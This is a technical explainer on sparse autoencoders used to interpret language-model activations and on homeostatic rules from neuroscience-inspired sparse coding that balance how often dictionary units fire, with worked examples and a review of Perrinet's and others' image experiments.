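# Homeostatic balancing of units in sparse autoencoders and the separation of features

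## Sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and competition between units

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Its hidden layer has thousands or millions of units, and only a few should be active on any one input. Training tends to distribute activity poorly across these units, with some never firing and a handful firing on a large share of inputs.

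Neuroscientists met a version of this problem earlier, in models of the visual cortex that learn to describe photographs with a few active units at a time. They addressed it with a homeostatic rule, which slowly adjusts a unit's gain or threshold to move its activity towards a set level. Such rules are often designed to make all units fire equally often, a condition called equal use or, in the sparse coding literature, fair competition.

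### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the activation vector, and each entry in the list is a neuron. Few neurons track only one property of the text, which makes the model harder to interpret. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. It responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

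The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more than $n$ features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up a faint false signal.

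*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a network stores two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, in a single number $h$. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability $p$. The network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$ and reads the features back as $\max(h, 0)$ and $\max(-h, 0)$. This fails only when both features are present, because then $h = 0$ and both are read as absent. The expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing $f_1$ perfectly and always reading $f_2$ as 0 gives an error of $p$, so sharing $h$ is better whenever $p < 1/2$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing makes the error fifty times smaller.

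Rarity therefore makes superposition worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues found the same in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. They represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was absent 90% of the time.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Whether or not superposition is the cause, individual neurons are the wrong directions to interpret, and other directions work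 better. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many of the features researchers have since found are much closer to having a single meaning than individual neurons are.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions. Its dictionary is a set of $M$ directions, one per unit, whose weighted sum reconstructs the activation vector. $M$ is normally much larger than $n$; Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 units for 512 neurons. With so many directions, the same vector has infinitely many decompositions. Requiring that only a few directions take part narrows these down.

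In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an activation vector $x$ passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

In the encoder, unit $i$ computes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ and adds a bias. The result is its pre-activation $z_i$, and the function $\sigma$ turns most pre-activations into zero. In the decoder, the columns $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and each active unit adds its own direction in proportion to its activity $f_i$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

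$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a charge for activity, and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between them.

Designs differ mainly in how they make $f$ sparse. Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the L1 norm for $S$, which is the sum of the activities. The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activity, so it also shrinks the values of units that should be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used a TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The JumpReLU design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each unit its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, passes $z_i$ unchanged above the threshold and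 returns zero below it, and its penalty counts the active units. That count does not vary smoothly with a threshold, so training relies on an estimate of how the average loss would change with the threshold. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, still chose JumpReLU for a large set of autoencoders trained on the Qwen3 language models.

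Units compete in all of these designs. In TopK the competition is explicit, because a unit fires only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest. With ReLU or JumpReLU, each unit fires when its own pre-activation exceeds a fixed threshold, and units compete through the reconstruction error during training. Once one unit accounts for part of $x$, a second unit with the same direction can reduce the error less.

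### The older model of images

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for a dictionary that would describe photographs of natural scenes with few active units. The model is

$$I = \Phi a + \varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is a small patch of an image, the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary, $a$ holds one coefficient per unit, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 192 units came to represent short edges at particular places, angles and scales, much like the cells at the first stage of the visual cortex.

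This is the decoder of a sparse autoencoder under other names. The cost functions match too. Perrinet (2010), in *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations*, uses

$$C_0 = \frac{1}{2v}\,\|I - \Phi a\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a\|_0,$$

with $v$ the variance of the noise and $\|a\|_0$ the number of non-zero coefficients. Up to scaling, that is the loss for JumpReLU. Both models allow more directions than dimensions, a case that Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined for the visual cortex, and both learn the dictionary from unlabelled data.

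These methods differ in how they find the coefficients. Olshausen and Field solve a separate optimisation problem for each image patch. Perrinet selects units one at a time, each time choosing the unit that best matches what the earlier ones left unexplained. A sparse autoencoder uses only its encoder, which computes the coefficients in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred this partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger search could find features that the language model itself cannot access.

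Besides compression, Olshausen and Field wanted coefficients as close as possible to statistical independence, meaning that knowing which units are active does not help predict whether another is. To check the algorithm, they built artificial images from known components, which it recovered correctly. In the simplest of these tests, though, every component appeared independently of the others and with the same distribution, so independence and equal use were already built into the data.

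### A dictionary of five units

Most of the vocabulary for what goes wrong fits into a dictionary of five units in a space of four dimensions. Suppose that the text consists of the kinds of token below, in the shares given, and that training has produced this pattern of firing:

| Kind of token | Share of text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "short" | 1% | – | fires | – | – | – |
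| words with a capital L ("Lima") | 2% | fires | – | fires | – | – |
| words with a small l ("lamp") | 4% | fires | – | – | fires | – |
| all other words | 73% | fires | – | – | – | – |
| numbers and punctuation | 20% | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Firing frequency** | | 79% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

A unit's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active. L0 is the average number of units active on one input, and it equals the sum of the firing frequencies, here 0.86. A penalty on L0 depends only on this sum, so it is the same whether one unit does nearly all the firing or all five fire equally often, at 17% each. The even share is much smaller at realistic sizes. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 units to an L0 of 80, so the average firing frequency was half a percent.

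Unit 5 is a dead unit, which Gao and colleagues define as one that has not fired in ten million tokens. Unit 1 is a dense unit, one that fires on a large share of inputs, usually more than a tenth. In autoencoders with 131,000 units, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of units were dense, or under 80. Dense units are not necessarily mistakes. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) deleted the subspace that the dense units covered from a model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Almost no dense units appeared in the new autoencoder, which suggests that the original ones had been tracking something the model represents nearly all the time.

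Units 3 and 4 show feature splitting, the division of one feature ("starts with L") among several more specific units. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this pair in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Splitting usually increases with the number of units in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in a dictionary of 512 units, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Splitting does limited harm, since each unit still has a clear meaning.

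Units 1 and 2 show the more troublesome fault, feature absorption, in which a general unit fails to fire where a more specific unit has taken over its content. Unit 1 appears to detect words, but it does not fire on "short". Unit 2's direction includes the "word" component as well as its own, so one active unit can represent both, which slightly lowers L0. Chanin and colleagues found a real case in which one unit fired on tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a unit for that word fired instead. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" unit's direction, switching that unit off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. Looking only at examples on which the general unit fired would not have revealed the gap.

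### How an early lead grows

Go back to the start of training, when the five directions are random. The learning rule for the dictionary in Perrinet's model is

$$\Phi_i \leftarrow \Phi_i + \eta\,a_i\,(I - \Phi a),$$

after which each direction returns to length one. The factor $a_i$ means that a unit which did not fire does not change.

In this example, the inputs "lamp" and "sand" are vectors of length one. They partly overlap because both are words, and their cosine is 0.5. By chance, unit 1 has a cosine of 0.30 with "lamp" and 0.20 with "sand", while unit 5 has 0.25 with each. The other three units match both inputs worse. Only the best-matching unit fires, and its coefficient is its cosine with the input. The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5, which is high but keeps the example short.

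When "lamp" comes first, unit 1 wins it with a cosine of 0.30 to unit 5's 0.25. The update moves unit 1 towards "lamp", raising that cosine to 0.43. Because the two words overlap, unit 1's cosine with "sand" also rises, from 0.20 to 0.26. Unit 1 therefore wins "sand" too, by 0.26 to 0.25, although unit 5 would have won it before the first update. After the second update, unit 1's cosines with "lamp" and "sand" are 0.48 and 0.38, while unit 5's are both still 0.25. Unit 1 drifts towards whatever words have in common and ends up dense, and unit 5, falling further behind, ends up dead. Which unit wins both words depends on their order. If "sand" had come first, unit 5 would have won it and then won "lamp" by 0.302 to 0.300.

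The sketch exaggerates the problem by allowing only one winner per input. If several units may fire, later ones are chosen to match what the first has left over, and a unit that learns slowly can find something to match there. Perrinet nevertheless describes this family of algorithms as unstable without homeostasis, for the reason in the sketch. The first units to learn tend to match the most conspicuous structure, which makes the algorithm more likely to select them again. Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem, since a unit that has stopped firing gets little chance to learn. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of units die without countermeasures, though other units' early lead may not be the only cause.

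A homeostatic rule breaks the loop by handicapping units that win too often or helping those that win too seldom. Perrinet argues that this does more than keep units in use. On this view, competition works best when it is fair, and fairness leads to a more efficient code and to independent components. Applied to language models, the argument involves three separate claims: that balancing keeps units alive, that it makes the code more efficient, and that it improves disentanglement, the degree to which each unit corresponds to one feature and each feature to one unit. The example of "lamp" and "sand" supports only the first claim. Disentanglement matters most for interpreting a model, so the main question is whether balancing the units brings each one closer to representing a single feature.

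A small experiment by Chanin and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They trained four units on artificial data with four features, one present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, every unit matched exactly one feature, although one unit fired five times as often as the rest. They then let one of the rare features occur only alongside the common one. This led to absorption, with the common feature's unit no longer firing when that rare feature was present. The unit's firing frequency must have dropped from 25% to 20%, so the dictionary that matched the features less well had the more even firing frequencies.

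## How homeostatic rules balance units in sparse coding

Homeostatic rules in sparse coding are named after the tendency of living neurons to return to their usual level of activity after a disturbance. Each living neuron has its own usual level, so equal use of all units is an additional assumption in the models.

### Set levels in the cortex

Blocking the firing of cultured cortical neurons for a day or two strengthens their incoming synapses, while overstimulating the neurons weakens them. Biologists call this synaptic scaling. It multiplies the strengths of all of a neuron's inputs by roughly the same factor, so the neuron still responds most strongly to the same inputs while its overall activity moves back towards its set level.

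This process doesn't require neurons to share a set level, and cortical neurons fire at very different average rates. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, cite recordings from the auditory cortex in which average rates followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve and a few neurons fire far more than the rest. Other recordings, from awake rats, showed an exponential distribution, which is also very uneven.

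Let $p_i$ be the firing frequency of unit $i$ and $p_i^*$ its target frequency. Homeostasis moves $p_i$ towards $p_i^*$. Equal use also requires that $p_i^* = p_0$ for every unit, and the sparsity of the code then fixes $p_0$ at L0 divided by the number of units $M$. Perrinet justified this requirement in 2010 by arguing that neurons in one assembly compete with each other and should, before any particular image arrives, carry similar information. The argument is most convincing when the units represent interchangeable things, such as edges at different positions.

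### Thresholds that rise with use

The simplest rules adjust a threshold. In 1990 Peter Földiák built a network that learns a sparse code from three local mechanisms, which Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, summarise. Connections from the input are Hebbian, meaning that they strengthen when both ends are active together. Connections between units are anti-Hebbian, so units that fire together come to inhibit each other. The third mechanism controls each unit's threshold:

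$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta_\theta\,(y_i - p)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it does not, $p$ is the target frequency and $\eta_\theta$ is a small learning rate. With a target of 5%, the threshold rises by $0.95\,\eta_\theta$ each time the unit fires and falls by $0.05\,\eta_\theta$ each time it stays silent. These changes cancel when the unit fires on 5% of inputs. If it fires less often, the threshold keeps falling, which makes the unit easier to activate.

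The threshold rule does not make units differ from one another, since two identical units that fire on the same 5% of inputs would satisfy it. Földiák's network separates them through inhibitory connections, whose strength $W_{ij}$ changes in proportion to $y_i y_j - p^2$. Two independent units that each fire on 5% of inputs would fire together on 0.25% of them, and the inhibition grows if they fire together more often than that. Földiák and Endres describe the result as a combination of uncorrelated components, which is due to the inhibition at least as much as to the thresholds.

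SAILnet, the network of Zylberberg and colleagues, applies the same two rules to spiking neurons. Each unit builds up a voltage from the pixels of an image patch, and some of the voltage leaks away. When it crosses the unit's threshold, the unit emits a spike, inhibits its neighbours and resets. The network counts the spikes over 50 time steps, then adjusts thresholds and connections. *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* expresses the whole scheme as one function:

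$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{m,i}(X_i - \Phi_{mi}a_m)^2 + \sum_m \theta_m (a_m - p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{m,n} W_{mn}(a_m a_n - p^2)$$

The first term is an approximate reconstruction error, with $X_i$ the brightness of pixel $i$ and $a_m$ the activity of unit $m$. In the other two terms, the thresholds and inhibitory connections act as Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights that increase for as long as a constraint is exceeded. The weight $\theta_m$ on each unit's activity increases until the unit's average activity falls to $p$. Ordinary sparse coding instead uses a single weight $\lambda$ for all units, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn their thresholds by reducing the overall loss, with no target frequency.

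Balancing also helps SAILnet's learning rule approximate Perrinet's. Perrinet's rule depends on $I - \Phi a$, the error left by all the units together, and a synapse in the brain is unlikely to have that information. SAILnet's rule subtracts only the unit's own contribution. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that the two rules approximately agree, averaged over several images, when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. SAILnet's thresholds and inhibition keep activity sparse and uncorrelated.

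The trained units still fired at different rates, however. Zylberberg and colleagues trained 1,536 units on patches of natural images, switched learning off and counted spikes. The distribution of rates peaked near the common target but was broad and roughly lognormal. The spread stopped shrinking as they presented more images, so it was not caused by too small a sample. They attributed it mainly to the size of the learning steps. During learning, each threshold keeps jumping above and below the value that would give the target rate, and switching learning off freezes it at its current value. Smaller steps narrowed the spread without changing its general shape.

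They concluded that unequal rates in the cortex do not rule out a common set level. That is fair, but neurons with different set levels would also produce unequal rates, so measuring the rates at one time cannot distinguish the two explanations. Recording the same neurons over a long period would be more informative. If large learning steps cause the inequality, a neuron that fires often now should fire less often later, whereas a neuron with a high set level of its own should continue to fire more often than most.

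### Equal variance in SparseNet

SparseNet, the algorithm with which Olshausen and Field learned edges from photographs, regulates the strength of the coefficients. It keeps a running average $V_i$ of each unit's squared coefficient and compares it with a common goal $\sigma_g^2$. It then changes the length $g_i$ of the unit's direction:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i \left(\frac{V_i}{\sigma_g^2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

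An underused unit has a low $V_i$, so the rule shortens its direction. The unit contributes $a_i\Phi_i$ to the reconstruction, so a shorter direction needs a larger coefficient to make the same contribution. For example, if the goal is 1, $V_i$ is 0.25 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the direction shrinks to half its length. The coefficient then doubles for the same contribution, and its average square rises fourfold to 1. According to Perrinet, the larger coefficient also raises the unit's chance of being among the active ones, because SparseNet applies the same sparseness cost to every unit. A smaller $\alpha$ spreads the correction over many steps.

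In *An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Perrinet (2019) writes the same update as a change to a unit's gain. The update balances the units only if "gain" means the length of the direction, as in the explanation above, because multiplying an underused unit's response by a number below one would make it even less likely to fire.

Units with equal variance can still be used unequally. A unit that fires on 1% of inputs with a coefficient of 10 has the same average square as one that fires on every input with a coefficient of 1. Perrinet similarly notes that a unit that wins often early in training ends up with a more sharply peaked distribution of coefficients, which is hard to detect from its variance. The rule also depends on a coding method in which the length of a direction affects the outcome. Matching pursuit, the method Perrinet uses to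 select units one at a time, ignores length.

### The matching pursuit loop

With all directions at length one, the loop for an image patch $I$ runs as follows:

1. Set every coefficient $a_i$ to zero and compute each unit's match with the image, $\bar a_i = \langle I, \Phi_i\rangle$.
2. Select the unit $i^*$ with the largest match.
3. Record its match as its coefficient, $a_{i^*} = \bar a_{i^*}$.
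4. Remove what it has explained from every unit's match: $\bar a_i \leftarrow \bar a_i - a_{i^*}\langle \Phi_{i^*}, \Phi_i\rangle$.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the remaining error is small enough or the permitted number of units is active.

Suppose three units have matches of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30. The first two point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.9, and the third is at right angles to the first. The first unit wins. Step 4 then reduces the second unit's match to $0.70 - 0.80 \times 0.9 = -0.02$, because the first unit already accounts for nearly everything the second could have. The third unit's match stays at 0.30, so it wins the next round even though its original match was lower than the second unit's.

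Each selection lowers the squared error by the square of the winning coefficient, here 0.64 and then 0.09. For a given dictionary, selecting the largest match therefore lowers the error most in a single step, and any rule that sometimes selects another unit reduces the error more slowly. A homeostatic rule has to make up for this by producing a better dictionary.

### Selecting by rank

In his 2010 rule Perrinet changed only step 2. Each unit keeps a record of its own past coefficients in the form of a cumulative distribution,

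$$z_i(\bar a_i) = P(a_i \le \bar a_i),$$

which is the share of past inputs on which the unit's coefficient was no higher than its present match. The loop selects the unit with the largest $z_i(\bar a_i)$. A match of 0.25 that is exceptional for one unit can therefore beat a match of 0.40 that is ordinary for another. The coefficient recorded in step 3 is still the plain match, so the reconstruction remains correct.

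After coding each image, the algorithm updates the record:

$$z_i(a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_h)\,z_i(a) + \eta_h\,\delta(a_i \le a)$$

The last factor is 1 if the unit's latest coefficient was at most $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $\eta_h$ sets how fast the influence of old inputs decays. All units begin with the same function, so the first selections are the same as in ordinary matching pursuit.

This is enough to break the loop in the earlier example, where unit 1 won "lamp" and then beat unit 5 to "sand" by 0.26 to 0.25. Suppose the starting function is $z(a) = a$ and $\eta_h$ is 0.05. After "lamp", unit 1 has a recorded coefficient of 0.30 and unit 5 has one of 0. When "sand" arrives, unit 1's match of 0.26 is below its recorded coefficient, so it scores $0.95 \times 0.26 \approx 0.25$. Unit 5's match of 0.25 is above its recorded coefficient, so it scores $0.95 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \approx 0.29$.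 Unit 5 wins "sand" and moves towards it, so each unit now has a word.

Perrinet argues that ranking each value within its unit's own history spreads every unit's values evenly between 0 and 1, so each unit has the same chance of holding the highest rank. The even spread is not quite enough to guarantee equal chances. If two units always respond identically and a third responds independently of them, the third holds the highest rank half the time, and the identical pair shares the other half.

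The record corrects much of this because it includes the inputs on which a unit was not selected. In Perrinet's later experiments, 21 of 676 units were active on each patch, so about 97% of an average unit's record was zeros. Even a weak match gets a rank of 0.90 for a unit active on 10% of inputs, and 0.995 for a unit active on 0.5%. The more frequent unit can exceed 0.995 only with a response in the top 5% of its nonzero ones. The rule therefore regulates how often a unit fires as well as how strongly.

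Because the ranks depend on past coefficients and the coefficients depend on the ranks, Perrinet updates the record gradually, though generally faster than the dictionary changes. As the units become similarly selective, their functions $z_i$ converge, and ranking by $z_i$ gives the same order as ranking by the match itself. Ordinary matching pursuit can then code new images with the finished dictionary, without the rule.

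In 2019 Perrinet called this method histogram equalisation and attached it to an explicit cost. To the reconstruction error and the count of active units he added a third term, $\mu W$, with

$$W = \sum_i \int_{a \ge 0} |P_i(a) - P_0(a)|\,da$$

Here $P_i$ is the cumulative distribution of unit $i$'s coefficients and $P_0$ is the average over all units. The integral is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. $W$ is zero only when all units have the same distribution of coefficients, including the same share of zeros. This is stricter than equal use, because units that fire equally often can still respond with very different strengths.

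### Quotas

Histogram equalisation has to store a whole function for every unit. Cheaper rules track one number, the unit's firing frequency.

Sandin and Martin-del-Campo (2016), in *Dictionary Learning with Equiprobable Matching Pursuit*, required every unit to be used equally often. Their units are short waveforms that can occur at any moment in a sound recording. The algorithm codes five seconds of sound at a time, repeatedly selecting the best match among the units that are still below a fixed quota of uses, and stops when every unit has reached the quota. With 32 units and one selection for every 20 samples of a recording at 48,000 samples a second, each unit occurs 75 times a second. Every unit therefore learns, even if its matches are poor at first.

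Matching pursuit made the same number of selections with and without the quota, so both codes were equally sparse. With the quota, learning was slower at first, but the reconstructions eventually became more accurate. After about 1,000 seconds of training sound, the quota version also did better than orthogonal matching pursuit, which takes more computation and readjusts the earlier, overlapping coefficients after each selection. At high levels of added noise, the quota versions recovered the original signal better than orthogonal matching pursuit did without a quota. These results support the claim that balancing makes a code more efficient, although the accuracy tests used a single 155-second rock track.

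Sandin and Martin-del-Campo recommend the method for complex signals that have more independent components than the dictionary has units. When there are enough units, they would prefer to learn one for each component, which they do not generally expect equal selection to achieve. If one component occurs ten times as often as another, for example, giving each its own unit means that the units are used unequally. Equal selection would therefore force the common component to spread over several units or the rare component's unit to represent something else as well.

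A strict quota works for sound because each waveform can occur hundreds of times within five seconds. In Perrinet's image model a unit can be active only once per patch, so the balance has to hold over many patches. Perrinet therefore adapted the idea with a running average,

$$p_i \leftarrow (1-\eta_h)\,p_i + \eta_h\,\hat p_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of the latest batch on which the unit was active. A gate then multiplies the unit's match by 1 while $p_i$ is below $p_0(1+\alpha_h)$ and by 0 once it is above. The constant $\alpha_h$ allows a small excess. This gate treats a unit that never fires exactly like one just under its limit. Both are free to compete, and the silent unit benefits only when stronger rivals drop out.

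### A gain set by firing frequency

Perrinet's own simplification replaces the gate with a gain that varies smoothly. Step 2 of matching pursuit now selects the largest $\gamma_i \bar a_i$ among the units with positive matches, where

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\log p_i}{\log p_0}$$

With 21 of 676 units active, $p_0$ is about 0.031. A unit that fires at that frequency has a gain of 1. One that fires on 10% of patches has a gain of $\log 0.10 / \log 0.031 \approx 0.66$, and one that fires on 0.5% has a gain of about 1.53. If the frequent unit has a match of 0.50 and the rare one a match of 0.25, multiplying by the gains gives scores of 0.33 and 0.38, so the rare unit wins. Its coefficient is again its match without the gain, 0.25.

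The formula follows from an assumption about the matches, namely that they have an exponential distribution. Suppose that a unit fires when its match exceeds a level $t$ and that its average match is $s_i$. Then

$$p_i = e^{-t/s_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_i = \frac{t}{-\log p_i}$$

To fire with frequency $p_0$, the unit would need an average match of $t/(-\log p_0)$. Dividing this by its current average gives the factor by which its matches must be scaled, $\log p_i/\log p_0$. The derivation is only approximate for matching pursuit, where a unit's match has to exceed those of the other units rather than a fixed level $t$.

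Even under that assumption, the gain cannot make the frequencies equal by itself. If it brought the 10% unit down to 3.1%, the formula would return a gain of 1, and with a gain of 1 the unit fires on 10% of patches. With the dictionary held fixed, the unit settles at about 5.9%, where its gain is 0.81, and the unit that starts at 0.5% rises to about 1.4%. Földiák's threshold has no such limit, because it accumulates corrections until the average is on target. Under Perrinet's gain, the rest of the balancing has to come from changes in the dictionary, as units that fire more often get more chances to learn and their matches improve.

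The gain is more effective for units that have stopped firing. A silent unit's running average shrinks by the same factor with every batch, so its logarithm falls steadily and the gain rises linearly. If $\eta_h$ is 0.01 and a unit starts at the target frequency, 1,000 silent batches bring its gain to about 3.9, and there is no upper limit. If the unit has a positive match with some part of the data, it is eventually selected and starts learning again. This supports the claim that balancing keeps units alive, but the match that revives a unit may be a poor one. What the unit then represents depends on the data and the other units.

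On image patches, Perrinet found that the gain came close to histogram equalisation in final cost, and closer than the gate did.

The derivation in the 2019 paper mistakenly introduces the gain as a way to *minimise* the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which could mislead a reader about the purpose of all these rules. Equal use maximises this entropy when the total activity is fixed, and the paper later calls equal probabilities the solution of a maximum entropy problem. The mistake does not affect the formula for the gain.

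In their sound experiments, Sandin and Martin-del-Campo measured how evenly the units were used by computing the entropy of the selections. With 32 units, this ranges from zero, when the same unit is always selected, to 5 bits, when all are selected equally often. Ordinary matching pursuit gave 3.5 bits on the music, as much as about 11 equally used units would give, and the quota raised this to 5 bits. Because that maximum follows directly from the quota, the evidence of a better code is the gain in reconstruction accuracy.

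### Equal use as a prior

The same idea can enter a probabilistic model as a prior, which is the probability the model gives to a unit being active before it sees the data. Warner, Ruda and Sommer (2022), in *A probabilistic latent variable model for detecting structure in binary data*, looked for groups of retinal neurons that tend to fire together. Each hidden unit in their model stands for one such group, and at first every unit had the same prior probability $Q$ of being active. Trained models often left some of the hidden units unused, so they tried what they call a homeostatic egalitarian prior, crediting the idea to Perrinet:

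$$Q_a = Q\,\frac{\bar r}{r_a}$$

Here $r_a$ is the number of times the model has inferred that unit $a$ was active, and $\bar r$ is the average over all units. The rule doubles the prior probability of a unit used half as often as average and halves that of a unit used twice as often as average.

Warner and colleagues report more even use of the hidden units "in some cases". A prior would be expected to have a partial effect, because the data can outweigh it. If a common group of neurons fires together clearly enough, the model can still infer that the unit for that group is active, even when the unit is already well above the average, whereas a quota would have excluded it.

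## What homeostasis changed in features learned from images

Perrinet tested homeostatic rules on photographs in 2010 and again in 2019. In both experiments, the rule visibly changed what the units learned but barely changed the accuracy of the reconstructions. Homeostasis clearly improved some broader measures of efficiency, but part of the score on those measures comes from using the units equally.

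### The two experiments

In 2010 Perrinet cut the photographs from the original SparseNet work into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The images were already whitened, so fine detail counted for as much as broad areas of light and dark. Each dictionary had 324 units and learned for 20,000 steps. One learned with selection by rank, and another with the same algorithm but with the homeostatic rule switched off, so any difference between these two comes from the rule. A third dictionary came from SparseNet, which is a looser comparison because SparseNet also finds its coefficients differently.

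In the larger 2019 experiment, Perrinet trained 676 units on patches of 21 by 21 pixels from outdoor scenes, with exactly 21 units active on each patch, for 4,096 epochs (rounds of training). Perrinet compared SparseNet's variance rule, histogram equalisation, the gate and the gain based on firing frequency with a control that only kept every direction at length one, and repeated the comparison over ten runs. Part of the motivation was that learning without homeostasis had gradually worsened as the number of units grew.

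### What the units learned

Vision researchers draw each unit's direction as a small picture and call it a filter. The dictionaries learned with homeostasis in 2010 consisted of short edges, as in SparseNet. Without homeostasis, some filters were broader and less localised, and others were fine stripes that matched textures better than edges. The dictionary learned with selection by rank had none of these textural filters. It was still more varied than SparseNet's, whose edges were thinner and more localised, so selection by rank had not simply made all the filters alike.

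Perrinet (2019) displayed the nine most used and nine least used filters under each rule. Without homeostasis the set was uneven. With histogram equalisation all units ended up equally likely to be selected, and the filters were more uniformly tuned to edges at particular orientations. *Efficient learning of sparse image representations using homeostatic regulation* (Boutin and Perrinet, 2017) had already reported the same change and found that the choice of coding algorithm mattered little by comparison. All of these judgements were made by eye, so they show that the dictionaries looked different, but not how many units changed or by how much.

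The 2019 paper also applies the frequency-based gain to a convolutional network, in which each unit scans the whole image for one small pattern, called a kernel. The network had one layer of 20 kernels and learned from a database of faces. From the same starting point, the kernels' activation counts stayed uneven without the gain and evened out with it, as intended. Perrinet left for later work the question of whether balanced kernels are better for classifying images.

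### Reconstruction error

The fairest test of efficiency in either paper is in an inset to a 2010 figure. Perrinet coded 100,000 patches with ordinary matching pursuit, using each of the three dictionaries in turn, and plotted the remaining error against the number of active units. This test gives no credit for how evenly the units are used. The dictionary learned without homeostasis did slightly worse than the other two.

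Even a slight deficit is informative because the control dictionary had learned with ordinary matching pursuit, which should have given it the advantage. Perrinet concluded that learning without homeostasis had become stuck in a local minimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve although better ones exist. Homeostasis avoided this, which supports the claim that balancing makes a code more efficient, but the gain was small.

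The SparseNet dictionary and the one learned with selection by rank were about equally efficient, including when Perrinet coded both with the same, more thorough version of matching pursuit. In 2019 Perrinet again wrote that "the coding accuracy did not vary much" at the end of training, although the features did.

### Where the larger gains came from

In Perrinet's 2010 work, the difference became much larger when the receiver of the code was given only which units fired and in what order, and had to estimate their coefficients from that order. The error was then much higher for the dictionary learned without homeostasis than for the one learned with it, and SparseNet's error was in between.

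Two parts of this measure favour equal use. The first is the number of bits used to name each active unit. Perrinet counted $\log_2 M$ bits, about 8.3 with 324 units. This is the lowest possible average only if all units are selected equally often. Otherwise, a code can use short names for common units and long names for rare ones, as Morse code does with letters, which lowers the average to the entropy of the selections. In Sandin and Martin-del-Campo's music experiment, such a code could have used 30% fewer bits to name the units that ordinary matching pursuit selected. Counting the same number of bits for every unit leaves out this saving for unevenly used dictionaries.

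The second part is the estimate of the coefficients. If unit $i$ comes in place $r$, the receiver assigns it the value

$$\hat a_i = z_i^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{r}{M}\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the unit's own cumulative distribution. A unit in tenth place out of 324, for instance, gets the value that it exceeds on 10/324, or 3.1%, of patches.

Suppose that ten units are active on every patch. Under equal use, each unit is active on 3.1% of patches, so all ten places correspond to values at which the unit is active. If a unit fires on only 0.5% of patches, the formula estimates its value in second place as the one it exceeds on 0.6% of patches. The unit is active less often than that, so the estimate is zero, even though the receiver has the information that the unit fired. For a unit that fires on 30% of patches, the estimate in tenth place will usually be too high, because it still comes from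 roughly the top tenth of the unit's active range. The estimates can therefore be poor even when the dictionary fits the images perfectly.

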